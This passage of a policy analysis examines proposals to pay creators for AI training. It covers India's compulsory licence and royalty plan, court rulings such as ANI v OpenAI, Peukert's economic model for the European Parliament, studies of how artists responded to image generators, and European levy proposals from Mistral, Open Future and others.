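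Developers have reason to object to a royalty on worldwide revenue, because most of that revenue comes from customers outside India. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion worldwide, including $500 million in India. A 1 per cent royalty on worldwide revenue would be $100 million, or 20 per cent of its Indian revenue. If 20 countries adopted the same rule, the developer would owe 20 per cent of its worldwide revenue. A developer that earns little in India might prefer to leave the country.

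Supporters can reply that developers earn money from Indian works wherever they sell a model trained on them. Indian revenue may also understate how much Indians use a model, because many use free versions. But the committee's justification better fits a royalty on Indian revenue alone, because it argued that India contributes to developers' revenue as a large market and that creators from India should receive a share of "such revenue".

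A royalty on Indian sales alone, like GEMA's proposed royalty on AI services in Germany, would avoid most of the objection but raise much less. In the example, 1 per cent of Indian revenue is $5 million, which would only just cover CRCAT's fixed costs. To raise $100 million, the rate would have to be 20 per cent.

The licence would also be harder to apply to training done abroad. When the Indian news agency ANI sued OpenAI, the Delhi High Court had to consider whether it could hear the case, because the company's servers were in the United States. This problem would be smaller if companies owed the royalty for offering a model in India, even if the amount depended on their worldwide revenue.

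### The earlier licence for broadcasters

India already has a compulsory licence for broadcasters, in section 31D of its Copyright Act. Parliament added it in 2012 after years of disputes between radio stations and record companies over fees. A broadcaster can use published songs and recordings if it notifies the owners in advance and pays them at a rate set by a tribunal.

Wynk, a music service belonging to the telecoms company Airtel, tried to use the Section 31D licence for streaming and downloads after it failed to agree a fee with the record company Tips. The Bombay High Court ruled against Wynk in 2019, and its appeal judges upheld the ruling in 2022. Section 31D requires the tribunal to set separate rates for radio and television and does not mention the internet. A download also gives the listener a copy to keep, which is closer to a sale than to a broadcast. The government had said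 in a 2016 memorandum that the section covered internet broadcasting, but the court held that the memorandum was not binding on it.

The judges read section 31D narrowly because it takes away owners' normal right to refuse. They would probably read a licence for AI training the same way, so a statute that mentioned only training might not cover a chatbot that looks up news articles to answer a question. ANI is suing over the use of its articles in ChatGPT's responses as well as in training.

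Setting the rates was also slow. The tribunal set the first radio rates under section 31D at the end of 2020, more than eight years after the section came into force. A few months later the government abolished the tribunal and passed its work to the courts. An AI committee that reviewed its rate every three years would have to work much faster, and until it set its first rate, developers would have less certainty than the plan promises.

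### The treaty test without an opt-out

Unlike the licence for broadcasters, a compulsory licence for AI training would have to pass the Berne Convention's three-step test.

The first step allows only "certain special cases", but the proposed licence would cover every kind of work and every commercial developer of generative AI. India could reply that the licence is limited to one purpose and to lawfully accessed works. But a licence limited to one purpose can still allow use on a large scale, and scale was part of the problem with the American exemption for bars and restaurants.

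The second step, on normal exploitation, may be harder still to meet. The committee's own paper lists deals between AI companies and publishers such as News Corp, Condé Nast and Le Monde, which a publisher could cite as evidence that selling access to developers is now a normal business. Supporters can answer that no such market exists for most individual authors. That argument would justify a licence for works that developers cannot realistically license otherwise, but India's plan also covers works whose owners are ready to sell access.

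Payment helps satisfy the third step, but a royalty of $9 or 45 cents would barely compensate an author who loses readers to the model. Senftleben's defence of broad exceptions also depends on an opt-out, which India does not offer.

The strongest reply is that Singapore allows commercial training on lawfully accessed works without payment or an opt-out, and owners cannot prevent it by contract. If that is compatible with the convention, a licence that also pays owners should be too. But no WTO panel has ruled on Singapore's exception. Supporters could also cite Japan's exception, but it does not apply where the use would unreasonably prejudice the owner's interests, and officials there consider whether the use would compete with the original work. India could reduce the treaty risk by adding a similar limit or by letting owners opt out.

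### A court ruling and a missing second paper

The committee did not decide whether training already infringes Indian copyright. It argued that trials and appeals would take years and that legislation could provide certainty sooner. Agrawal (2026), in *A Doctrinal Critique of the DPIIT Working Paper on Generative AI*, objects that the committee designed a remedy without first showing that anyone had been wronged. Parliament could still create a right to payment for future training, because it can change copyright law whether or not anyone broke the old law. Back payments are harder to defend, because if past training was legal, companies would be paying for something they had been free to do. If it was illegal, the payments would compensate copyright holders at an officially set rate.

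On 24 July 2026 the Delhi High Court gave developers some support on this point by refusing ANI an interim injunction against OpenAI. Srinivas and Vinu call the ruling the first Indian decision on whether training a language model infringes copyright in *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (2026). Justice Amit Bansal provisionally found that OpenAI's training on ANI's articles was fair dealing under section 52(1)(a), which covers private or personal use (including research), criticism, and the reporting of current events.

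Thyagarajan notes in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* that the court's reasoning differed from the committee's policy. Bansal thought developing a language model would be "economically unviable" if training required licences from many sources. This is an argument against separate licences, which the committee also wanted to avoid by proposing a single licence. The ruling is more damaging to the plan's political prospects, because developers who expect to train for free have little reason to accept a royalty.

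The decision may not last. The committee's paper had pointed out that Indian rulings on interim injunctions set no precedent and that parties can appeal them. *No news content for AI-training without licences* (2026), an opinion article in the Hindustan Times, warned developers not to treat the order as permission to ignore copyright.

The government has made little visible progress since the first paper. The committee's second paper was to cover the copyright status of AI-generated works and who is liable when they infringe. Rediff's *AI Copyright* (2025) reports that an official expected it within about two months. The committee had still not prepared it by October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). In November the Delhi High Court took up one of the main questions planned for that paper, whether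 an AI system can be an author, in an appeal by the computer scientist Stephen Thaler.

India's IT ministry is working on a separate consultation paper about general AI regulation. On 8 October the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised it within a month, but the ministry had not published it by 6 December. The ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). As of 6 December, the government had also not introduced a bill to create the training licence or CRCAT.

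## The European Parliament study's economic model

India's committee left open how high its royalty should be. The rate needs to be high enough to support new works but not so high that it drives people away from AI. *The economics of copyright and AI* (Peukert, 2025), written at the request of the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, builds a model to find the best rate and compares a compulsory licence with voluntary licensing, a free exception and an exception with an opt-out. The compulsory licence comes out best under most assumptions, which makes the study the fullest economic case for one so far.

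### Paying for new works

Peukert, an economist at the University of Lausanne, distinguishes the stock of existing works from the flow of new ones. Paying for the flow can affect how much people create, but paying for the stock produces no additional works, which is the windfall argument that India's committee recorded.

AI needs a continuing flow of new data because existing data go out of date. In one experiment, an automated news recommender lost all its benefit after a day and a half without fresh data on readers' clicks. Training data for language models age more slowly, and the study estimates that they lose half their usefulness in three to five years.

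The history of copyright gives this distinction some support. When Napoleon's conquests brought French copyright law to parts of Italy, composers there wrote more and better operas. Britain and the United States later lengthened copyright in existing works, which raised prices but led to few or no additional works.

A licence could therefore cover future works only, leaving disputes over past training to the courts. This would seem unfair to a novelist whose old books helped to train a model. Payments for old and new works may also be hard to separate, since publishers often use income from old books to pay for new ones.

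### How the model works

The model has four steps.

1. **The value of AI.** The most that any user would pay is A = σ^γ × D × μ^m. D is the stock of works and σ is the share that developers may use. The freshness ratio μ compares the number of new works with the number needed to replace those that have gone out of date, and cannot exceed 1. The exponents γ and m determine how much missing works and stale data reduce the value.
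2. **Price and use.** Developers pay a royalty r, a percentage of their sales. The price is A(1 − κ)/(1 − κr), and the number of users is (A/B) × κ(1 − r)/(1 − κr). B is how far the price must fall to attract one more user. The conduct parameter κ runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when developers compete more strongly.
3. **The pool.** Creators receive (1 − τ) × r × sales, where τ is the share that administration takes.
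4. **New works.** If the pool covers the cost of the works that creators would otherwise not have made, μ returns to 1. A higher royalty would then raise the price without improving AI, so the best rate is the lowest one that restores the flow.

Suppose that the keenest user of an AI service would pay $40 a month and that 100 million people would use it if it were free. The conduct parameter is 0.5, which gives the price a monopolist would charge, and administration takes 10 per cent of royalties. The last column assumes that creators receive nothing and make fewer new works, which reduces AI's value by 11 per cent.

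| | No royalty, same new works | 5% royalty, same new works | No royalty, fewer new works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per month | $20.00 | $20.51 | $17.73 |
| Users | 50.0 million | 48.7 million | 44.3 million |
| Developers' income after royalty | $1,000 million | $949 million | $786 million |
| Creators' income after administration | Nothing | $45 million | Nothing |
| Users' surplus | $500 million | $475 million | $393 million |

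Users' surplus is the difference between what AI is worth to them and what they pay. The royalty raises the price by 2.6 per cent and reduces the number of users by the same percentage. If it prevents the losses in the last column, users and developers are better off with it. If creators would have made the same works without it, users and developers lose $76 million and creators gain $45 million.

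The price formula probably overstates the harm to users in this example. A monopolist with no running costs would normally keep the price at $20, because a percentage royalty takes the same share of revenue at any price. A royalty can raise prices when a service has running costs, as real AI services do, but the model leaves those costs out.

### The calibration

Peukert based the model's inputs on published evidence where possible.

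| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Highest value a user places on AI (A) | $404 | Experiment offering Americans money to give up AI |
| Conduct parameter (κ) | 0.988 | Fitted to estimated US sales of about $2.25 billion |
| Fall in new works without payment | 21.4% | Uploads to the photo site Unsplash |
| Works going out of date each month | 1.5% | Ageing of language models and scientific papers |
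| Importance of freshness (m) | 0.5 | Judgement |
| Effect of missing works (γ) | 2.88 | Analysis of a large image dataset |
| Cost of one more work | $1.64 | Estimate for songs |
| Administration (τ) | 10% | Accounts of European collecting societies |

With γ at 2.88, opt-outs that remove 2 per cent of works lower the value of AI by almost 6 per cent. The assumed cost of administration is cautious, since the American collective for streaming royalties costs less than half as much.

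The study ranks policies by total welfare, which is the gains to users, developers and creators minus the costs of administration and extra works. The annual figures below are for the United States because the experiment on the value of AI surveyed Americans.

| Policy | Can developers use every work? | Does it pay for new works? | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory licence | Yes | Yes | $98.8 billion |
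| Voluntary licensing, equal bargaining power | Only with owners' permission | Yes | $84.6 billion |
| Free exception | Yes | No | $79.8 billion |
| Exception with opt-out | Except works taken out | No | $73.9 billion |

Under the compulsory licence, users gain $96.7 billion and developers $2.3 billion. Creators receive about $2.2 billion, but almost all of it covers the cost of the extra works, leaving them only $3 million better off. Under voluntary licensing they would gain about $32 billion after costs. Even if the study is right about society as a whole, owners have good reason to prefer voluntary licensing.

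### A royalty of half of sales

Peukert recommends a "modest" royalty, but the reported results imply a rate of about 51 per cent. Creators receive nearly as much as developers keep, and administration costs a further $243 million. A royalty this high would double the price of AI under the study's formula. Only about 1 per cent of users would stop using it, because the original price is far below what most of them would pay.

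The rate is this high mainly because the study assumes low sales. The study also cites an estimate of $7 billion for the industry's revenue, which would reduce the necessary royalty to about 26 per cent. With ten times the original sales, the royalty would be about 10 per cent and would raise the price by about a tenth. Since AI revenue has grown quickly, a modest royalty may now be enough, provided the cost of the missing works is about $2.2 billion.

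However, that cost has a weak basis. The study's appendix uses 404.5 both for the highest dollar value a user places on AI and for the size of the stock of works. If 1.5 per cent of 404.5 works need replacing, creators make 21.4 per cent too few replacements, and each missing work costs $1.64, the total is about 2.1, which is close to the reported cost in billions of dollars. Counting the stock in different units would have changed both the cost and the royalty.

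The comparison with voluntary licensing also favours the compulsory licence less than it seems to. The study reports administrative costs of $3.8 billion under voluntary licensing. These are 10 per cent of royalties, so royalties are about $38 billion. Developers keep only $1.3 billion, which means owners take more than 95 per cent of sales, whereas GEMA is asking for 30 per cent. The figures also imply that nearly all works are available to developers. The compulsory licence's $14 billion advantage therefore comes almost entirely from this extreme royalty rather than from the difficulty of finding scattered owners, which is the better argument for compulsion.

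Peukert warns that the numbers illustrate how the model works and are not policy advice, and provides an online tool for trying others.

### Setting the wrong fee

An official who sets the royalty will probably get it wrong. In the model, setting it too high does little damage, because the flow of new works is already sufficient and few users leave. Setting it too low leaves some new works unfunded, which reduces the value of AI for everyone. According to the study's formulas, a royalty ten percentage points too high would cost about $0.2 billion a year, compared with about $7 billion for one ten points too low. Peukert therefore advises regulators to err slightly on the high side.

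This advice depends on the model's assumption that developers have no running costs. A company that spends 60 per cent of its revenue on computing could not pay a 51 per cent royalty without raising its prices a lot.

The range of royalties at which a compulsory licence works better than voluntary licensing narrows if a few developers dominate the market, if administration takes more of the money, or if new works are expensive. The best royalty can then fall towards zero, which makes the licence much like a free exception. The range widens if competition is strong, administration is cheap, and users care a lot about fresh and complete data.

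### What creators did when AI arrived

Without a fall in new works, the compulsory licence would have no advantage over a free exception. Peukert describes four studies as finding similar declines of about a fifth on stock photo platforms, but two of them are about art-sharing sites, and the four measure different things.

Photographers on Unsplash let anyone use their pictures for free, even commercially. In August 2020 the site released data on 25,000 nature photographs for uses that included training commercial AI. Data on its other pictures were available only to researchers who applied for non-commercial use. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) compared photographers whose pictures were in the commercial set with those whose pictures were not. Photographers in the commercial set left the site more often, and those who stayed uploaded about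 40 per cent fewer pictures a month. The 21.4 per cent in the Parliament study comes from a later version of this research and covers the period after August 2022, when image generators became widely available.

Photographers with several pictures in the set reduced their uploads almost twice as much as those with only one, which suggests that the release caused the drop. But these photographers had been giving their work away, so they were probably not reacting to lost income, and a small royalty might not bring them back. Their activity on Instagram did not change.

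DeviantArt, an online art community, introduced an image generator called DreamUp in November 2022 and by default included its members' art in the training data. *Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024) compared 4,388 digital artists with 559 makers of jewellery, dolls and other crafts, whose work is harder for AI to imitate. No one in either group used AI. After the launch, the digital artists posted 21 per cent fewer works relative to the craft artists, although other versions of the estimate range from 10 to 19 per cent.

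Lin also followed 1,467 of these artists on Instagram and found no significant change there. They seem to have kept making art but posted less of it on DeviantArt. This is a problem for the Parliament study, which treats missing uploads as works that nobody made. A developer that can use Instagram posts would lose much less. The decline on DeviantArt continued even though the site switched to excluding art by default after only two days, so artists no longer had to opt out.

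*Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* examines two Chinese art platforms. Creators became less active on Lofter after it launched an image generator, and more active on Graffiti Kingdom after it banned AI-generated art. Lin, citing Huang, Fu and Ghose, gives the fall on Lofter as 40 to 50 per cent and notes that it persisted after the platform removed the generator. The Parliament study uses a decline about half as large.

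The fourth study is about competition from AI images. In December 2022, a large stock-image marketplace began to accept labelled AI images but kept them out of certain markets. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) used this difference to measure the effect on other artists. A newer version, *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026), reports that production of images made without AI fell by 15 per cent and their sales by 28 per cent. Total production more than doubled, and total sales rose by 82 per cent.

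*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* finds a similar effect on Pixiv, a Japanese art site. Illustrators uploaded less after a prominent image generator appeared, while comic artists, who need a consistent style across many pictures, were less affected. Illustrations also received fewer bookmarks. Kim and Jin add that the most exposed illustrators began drawing characters from a wider range of games and series, apparently to reduce their risk.

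The studies give good evidence that AI changes what people post, but weaker evidence that a royalty would reverse the change, because none of them tested whether paying creators for training brings them back. An artist who stopped posting in protest may care more about the right to refuse than about payment. An artist who lost customers to AI images would still face that competition with a royalty, although the extra income might make it worthwhile to continue.

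Peukert cites separate evidence that artists spend more time on their art when they expect to earn more from it. But publishers get much of the money from copyright, so creators may receive only part of a royalty.

There is less evidence on other kinds of work. People asked and answered fewer questions on Stack Overflow, a site for programmers, after ChatGPT appeared, probably because many asked the chatbot instead. *Creative work in the age of generative AI*, a study of artists' jobs, finds that exposure to AI is more strongly associated with changes in working hours than in earnings. Neither result shows how many fewer novels or news articles people would write without a training royalty.

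### If AI needs less new human work

The study treats technical progress in AI as given. In a footnote, Peukert acknowledges that better training methods could make fresh data less important, but expects the ranking to change only if royalties discourage innovation very strongly.

Developers could also train models on synthetic data, which AI generates. The study argues that this has limits because models can only recombine what they have seen and can deteriorate when trained repeatedly on their own output. That argument is strongest for news and culture, because a model cannot infer yesterday's events or next year's slang from older data. It is weaker for mathematics and programming, where developers can generate new problems and check the answers automatically.

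The table shows the results of the study's formulas for different values of m, the importance of freshness, with total welfare under the compulsory licence fixed at $98.8 billion.

| Importance of freshness (m) | Total welfare under a free exception | Advantage of the compulsory licence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the study's value) | $79.8 billion | $19.0 billion |
| 0.25 | $90.0 billion | $8.8 billion |
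| 0.1 | $96.8 billion | $2.0 billion |
| 0.05 | $99.1 billion | –$0.3 billion |

The compulsory licence remains better unless freshness hardly matters. Its advantage also shrinks if creators withhold less than the study assumes. If new works fell by 5 per cent, the licence would be worth about $4 billion a year more than a free exception. Nobody has measured m for a modern language model, and it probably differs between news, novels and computer code. If so, a single royalty on all AI sales would overpay for some kinds of work and underpay for others.

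### The case for keeping the opt-out

In September 2026, the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank, published *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a defence of the EU's current rules funded by Meta. Biga estimates that an exception without an opt-out could add €1.2 trillion to the EU's yearly output by 2035, compared with a system in which developers need permission for every work. The existing exception, which includes an opt-out, would preserve €942 billion of that gain. Biga regards the remaining €258 billion as the cost of letting owners opt out.

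Biga and Peukert both expect an opt-out to cost society more than a free exception, but they disagree about whether creators would keep producing without payment. Biga's headline figure of €942 billion comes from a comparison with a system of individual permissions. Peukert's preferred policy, a compulsory licence, needs no such permissions, so the figure does not measure how much better the opt-out would be than that policy.

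Biga has other objections that do apply to a compulsory licence. European developers have invested on the basis of the current rules, and changing them would take years of negotiation. Fees imposed before AI companies are profitable could hold back the industry that is supposed to pay creators. A royalty set as a percentage of sales would spare companies without sales, but a company with large sales and larger losses would still owe it. The brief also warns that developers could move abroad, though a royalty on European sales would reduce that risk.

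Implement Consulting Group's *The TDM Equation*, commissioned by Google and CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, also gives a figure of €1.2 trillion. It estimates that widespread use of generative AI would bring this gain each year under the EU's current rules, whereas Biga expects it only if the opt-out disappears. If the consultants are right, the €258 billion is still attainable with the opt-out in place. Radar Digital's *Germany may lose €155 billion with AI restrictions, ifo says* reports another estimate for the same clients, in which restrictions on training data could cost Germany €155 billion a year by 2034. These estimates may be right despite the industry's funding, but a fair comparison would also need to include the value of the works that creators might stop making.

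### Other economic models

Other models reach different conclusions, mainly because they make different assumptions about bargaining and data. *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence* assumes that too many works are involved for developers and copyright owners to negotiate. It compares full copyright with no copyright and finds that neither is better in all cases.

*Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises a model by the economists Yang and Zhang in which free training benefits society while data are plentiful but harms it when new human work becomes scarce. This supports Peukert's emphasis on the flow of new work. It also suggests that a government could wait for signs of scarcity before introducing a royalty, although by then many creators might have changed careers.

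Another proposal in the economic literature would let developers train first and let owners claim compensation for any harm afterwards. An author who lost $20 in sales could then claim $20 instead of accepting a standard payment of $3. But the author would have to prove that AI caused the loss, and for most individual works a lawsuit would cost far more than the claim is worth.

*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform that sells both creators' works and images from an AI trained on them, as some stock photo sites do. Suppose an illustrator needs to earn $500 a month to stay on the platform. If the platform doesn't pay for training, the illustrator has to earn the whole amount from selling pictures. The platform therefore keeps their price low enough to attract buyers, because otherwise the illustrator would leave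 and withdraw the training data. Once payments from AI revenue cover the $500, the platform can raise the price of the pictures and move their buyers to AI images, while the illustrator stays only as a supplier of data.

In this model, payment leaves creators better off and increases the total benefit to society, but users lose because prices rise. In Peukert's model, users gain the most and creators roughly break even. Luo and colleagues assume that one company sets both prices and that creators can withdraw their data. A national compulsory licence would stop creators from withdrawing it, and most AI developers do not control the price of novels or newspapers. The result is more relevant to picture libraries and music services that sell human work and AI output side by side, where a training payment could replace a creator's sales instead of adding to them.

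## European proposals for a levy on AI revenue

Peukert's model gives a way to choose a royalty rate, but not to divide the money among millions of works. European countries have faced a similar problem with private copying levies, which compensate copyright owners for copies people make at home by charging for blank media and devices. Several proposals now before the European Commission would apply the same idea to AI companies' revenue.

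### Levies on tapes and phones

In the 1950s, West Germans began using tape recorders to copy records and radio broadcasts. The Federal Court of Justice ruled that they needed permission, but GEMA, the music collecting society, could not tell who was copying what, so it wanted dealers to record the identity of everyone who bought a machine. In 1964 the court refused to require this, partly to protect privacy in the home. A year later West Germany legalised home copying and gave authors a claim to payment from the manufacturers of the machines.

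Most EU countries now have levies to pay for private copying. The EU's 2001 copyright directive lets member states allow such copying if copyright owners receive "fair compensation". In 2010, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this compensation must be based on the harm that the copying causes. Nobody can observe that harm directly. In France, a commission of rights holders, manufacturers and consumer groups sets the rates, using surveys of what people copy onto their devices. Rates differ widely between countries. In the early 2020s, a new phone with more than 64 gigabytes of storage carried a levy of €14 in France and €6.25 in Germany.

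Collecting societies divide levy income using surveys and data on sales and broadcasts. French law sets aside a quarter of all levy income for cultural projects such as festivals, then gives half of the remaining music money to authors and a quarter each to performers and producers. EU countries collected about €600 million a year in the early 2010s, and France alone typically collects more than €200 million a year.

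Businesses objected to paying for copies they did not make. A hospital, for example, might buy hard drives to store X-rays rather than songs. The 2010 ruling came from a dispute over a Spanish levy that also applied to such buyers, and the court held that countries could not charge them indiscriminately. Countries may still charge the levy on every device and refund businesses later, but the refund must be easy enough to obtain.

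Spain abolished its levy on private copying and instead paid copyright owners from the state budget, which reduced their compensation from about €115 million a year to about €5 million. The EU's Court of Justice rejected this system in 2016 because it did not ensure that the people making private copies bore the cost. Spain brought the levy back in 2017. Copyright owners paid through an AI levy would have similar reason to worry that a government could cut the rate after they had lost their right to refuse the use of their work.

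### Mistral's content levy

Tech.eu's *AI model giants should pay a levy to operate in Europe* (2026) reports that Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI developer Mistral, called in the Financial Times on 20 March 2026 for a levy on AI companies. In *AI companies should pay a content levy in Europe*, Mensch argued that American and Chinese companies train on European works under permissive rules at home, while European developers face a fragmented legal environment.

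Mistral's CEO has proposed that every commercial provider of AI models in Europe pay a share of its revenue, wherever it is based. According to ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*, the money would go to a central European fund for new content and the cultural sectors. In return, developers would no longer be liable for training on material accessible online. They could still sign licences for other material or uses. In its later response to the Commission, Mistral limited the levy to pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. Licences would cover fine-tuning and looking up documents.

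European Business Magazine's *Mistral Wants to Pay Europe for Its Content* puts the proposed levy at about 1 to 1.5 per cent of revenue. If AI companies earned €20 billion a year in the EU, a 1 per cent levy would raise €200 million, roughly what France alone collects for private copying. The proposed rate is far below the 30 per cent that GEMA wants for songs alone.

The technology site Liora traces Mistral's proposal to private copying levies. Those levies mainly compensate the owners of existing works, whereas Mistral's fund would invest in new ones. A novelist whose books had trained several models might therefore receive nothing, while a film-maker whose work no developer had used could receive a grant. The fund fits Peukert's argument for paying for the flow of new works, but it would be weak compensation for owners who lose control over existing ones.

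### Open Future's plan

Open Future, a European think tank that works on open access to knowledge, proposed a levy in *Beyond AI and copyright* (Keller, 2025), before Mistral did. In November 2026 it published a more detailed plan, *Sharing the Value of AI training*, after consulting Mistral and the German image-generation company Black Forest Labs, among others. Under this plan, a company would owe the levy once it commercially supplied access in the EU to a model trained on publicly available content, even if the model was trained outside the EU.

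The levy would be a percentage of the company's EU revenue from model access. This avoids the main objection to India's plan, which is that it would also charge for sales in other countries. Bundles would be a problem, as they are for songwriters, because the levy would depend on how much of the price is attributed to the AI product. If a company sold office software with an AI assistant for €20 a month, valuing the assistant at €2 instead of €10 would cut the levy by 80 per cent. Open Future has not yet settled how to measure use when customers do not pay for a model separately.

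The money would go into a single EU fund. Collecting societies would distribute the larger part to creators and other rights holders, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers, who could not sign away their claim. A fixed share would go to the "stewards" of public content, such as libraries, museums, public broadcasters and open knowledge projects like Wikipedia, most of whose volunteers do not belong to a collecting society. Bot Populi's *Who pays for the commons* contrasts this approach with India's, which remains tied to copyright.

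Open Future has not proposed a rate or said how large each share should be. At a rate of 2 per cent, for example, a developer with €500 million in EU revenue would pay €10 million. If stewards received a quarter of that, €7.5 million would remain for creators and rights holders across all the arts and the press.

In exchange for the levy, owners could no longer opt publicly available works out of training. They could still keep works out by putting them behind a paywall or another access control, and could license those works separately. This suits a newspaper that already has subscribers. It helps an illustrator much less, because illustrators need a public portfolio to find clients, and a paywall doesn't prevent training on copies that other people have posted. Owners would keep whatever rights they have over AI systems' use of their work to answer questions, which may matter more to news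 publishers than training does.

Researchers would not owe the levy, and neither would developers who release a model under an open-source licence. It would apply only when somebody supplied that model commercially. A cloud company that charged for access to an open model would owe the levy, even if a university had trained the model. A bank that downloaded the same model for its own staff might owe nothing, because it would not be supplying access to anyone else. Open Future lists the exact boundary for open models as an unsettled question.

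### What a levy does not count

India's compulsory licence would also charge a percentage of revenue, but it would pay for registered works and consider how heavily developers used each class of work. A pure levy does not license or count individual uses. Open Future's plan combines the two approaches by giving developers legal permission to train without requiring anyone to establish which works a model used.

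The levy would be cheap to collect because a fund could charge a few dozen companies and pass large sums to existing collecting societies without first building a register of works. The societies would still have to find the individual copyright owners, so some of the administrative cost would shift to them.

The levy would be a less accurate way to decide who pays. Mensch described the charge as "reflecting their use of content publicly available online", according to an AFP report in Columbia Gorge News. But revenue depends on sales, and a popular coding assistant may earn far more than an image generator while doing much less harm to illustrators.

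A levy could also discourage licensing. Suppose two developers of AI music generators each earn €100 million in the EU. One pays €5 million to license most of its training recordings and adds some public web pages, while the other trains entirely on publicly available material. Both owe €2 million under a 2 per cent levy, so the developer that bought licences pays €7 million in total and its rival pays €2 million. Letting developers deduct licence fees would help, but an official would then have to decide which fees paid for material that the levy already covered.

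The division of the money would also be inaccurate, as it is with private copying levies, but this is harder to justify. Germany adopted its levy on private copying because it could not monitor millions of households. AI developers are few, and they can keep records of what they download. Even a rough breakdown of their datasets would be a better basis for dividing the fund between text, images and music than surveys or political bargaining. It would not show how much each work contributed to the model, a problem attribution methods have not solved.

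Creative Commons, the organisation behind the best-known open licences for text and images, proposes a levy that would pay nothing to individual owners. Its *Key Issues* (2026) would put the money into a general information fund, with "no remuneration right", and keep the opt-out. The table compares the plans with a German proposal from late November, which Mills (2026) describes in *EU AI Tax Targets Publisher-Competing AI Output*.

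| Proposal | Can an owner keep a public work out of training? | Who receives the money? |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | No, for pre-training | A fund for new content and the cultural sectors |
| Open Future | Only by restricting access to it | Creators and rights holders, with a share for stewards |
| Creative Commons | Yes, by opting out | A fund for the shared information ecosystem |
| Germany | Yes, by opting out | Rights holders who allow training; the others negotiate licences |

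Germany would require payment only where AI output directly competes with human work, which ties the charge more closely to harm. The amount raised would depend on how direct competition is defined, which Germany has not settled. For example, an AI summary of a news report may replace the article for one reader and prompt another to read it.

### Parliament's preference for licensing

On 10 March 2026, ten days before Mensch published Mistral's plan, the European Parliament rejected a similar idea in a non-binding resolution, adopted by 460 votes to 71 with 88 abstentions (Lacourt, 2026, *European Parliament resolution on copyright and generative AI*). *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (European Parliament, 2026) opposes any "global licence" for training in return for a flat-rate payment. Although Mistral's levy would be a percentage of revenue rather than a fixed sum, the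 objection still applies, because members wanted owners and developers to negotiate a price that reflects the value of the works.

Parliament asked the Commission to help set up voluntary collective licences in each sector, open to individual creators and small businesses. Copyright owners could still refuse. The EU's Intellectual Property Office would support the licensing and keep a list of works whose owners had opted out. For the press, members also suggested presuming that a collecting society represents publishers for AI uses unless they prefer to license individually. This arrangement resembles an extended collective licence. Parliament's own economic study instead favoured a royalty set by law.

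To make negotiation work, Parliament wants developers to list every protected work they use. If a developer did not fully comply, courts would presume it had used the claimant's work unless it proved otherwise. A photographer, for example, would no longer need to find a picture in a developer's secret dataset. A developer that lost would also pay the photographer's reasonable legal costs.

The presumption would establish only that the developer used the work, not that the use was infringing. If the photographer had not opted out and the EU's mining exception covers AI training, the developer could admit the copying and still owe nothing. The rule would therefore help owners who have opted out far more than the scattered owners who have never heard of the opt-out, whom a levy is best suited to compensating.

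The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU and has more member states, has considered a tougher version. In *Copyright enforcement in the artificial intelligence environment* (Jensen, 2026), a committee of its parliamentary assembly proposed excluding AI training from the mining exception and adding compulsory final-offer arbitration, in which each side names a price and the arbitrator must choose one of them. This gives both sides a reason to make moderate offers.

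### Objections from owners and developers

Few respondents to the Commission's call for evidence wanted a levy. Open Future's *Squaring the Copyright and AI Circle* (2026) used a language model to classify the 432 responses, 241 of which came from rights holders. It found seven in favour of a levy, including Open Future's own. It classified 125 as preferring direct licensing, 76 as preferring collective licensing, and 49 as treating prior consent as the main issue. Another 40, mostly from technology companies and other businesses, opposed any new payment. Open Future has an interest in the result and warns that the counts are approximate, but the margin is too large for classification errors to explain.

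Large rights holders cite their existing deals as proof that the market works. If developers could train on public material for 1 per cent of revenue, they would have less reason to pay more for a licence, and a levy fund might give a publisher much less than its current contracts do. Open Future replies that even a well-functioning licensing market cannot cover most of what models learn from. Both are probably right. A levy could pay small owners, most of whom now receive nothing, and still leave the owners of valuable catalogues worse off, unless they can put those catalogues behind a paywall.

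Even a successful licensing market may not help authors much. *Removing copyright obstacles to AI training while ensuring author remuneration* discusses whether the EU's rules will lead to payments to individual authors as well as deals between companies. Open Future's guaranteed share for authors and performers addresses that concern more directly than Parliament's licences do, but its value depends on a percentage that nobody has proposed yet.

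Most technology companies that responded want to keep the current exception, and Meta wants to abolish the opt-out without adding a payment. Brussels Signal's *Tech industry sounds alarm over EP’s report on AI and copyright* (2026) reports that the industry also attacked Parliament's resolution, saying its stricter safeguards could impose crippling burdens on European innovators. A levy would be simpler to comply with than a requirement to list every work, but unprofitable companies would still owe it on their sales. France Digitale, which represents French start-ups, is more open to paying. It asked the Commission to explore an exception with mandatory compensation and no opt-out, presumably because its members cannot afford to negotiate with every publisher or defend many lawsuits.

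Ending the opt-out would create a treaty risk. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), delivered on 3 November in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google, found that the three-step test in copyright treaties did not call for a different interpretation of the existing mining exception. But that exception lets owners opt out, so the reasoning may not protect a scheme without an opt-out. The opinion advises the EU's Court of Justice but does not bind it. The court may not rule on training, because Szpunar considered those questions hypothetical, as nothing showed that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles.

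Germany's Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition suggested a flat-rate levy only as a temporary measure. Its long-term plan would give copyright owners new exclusive rights over training and the use of finished models, but only a claim to fair compensation for training on material collected from the web. A temporary levy would pay creators sooner, but it could be as hard to remove as the compulsory licences that the US Copyright Office warned about.

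### The Commission's review

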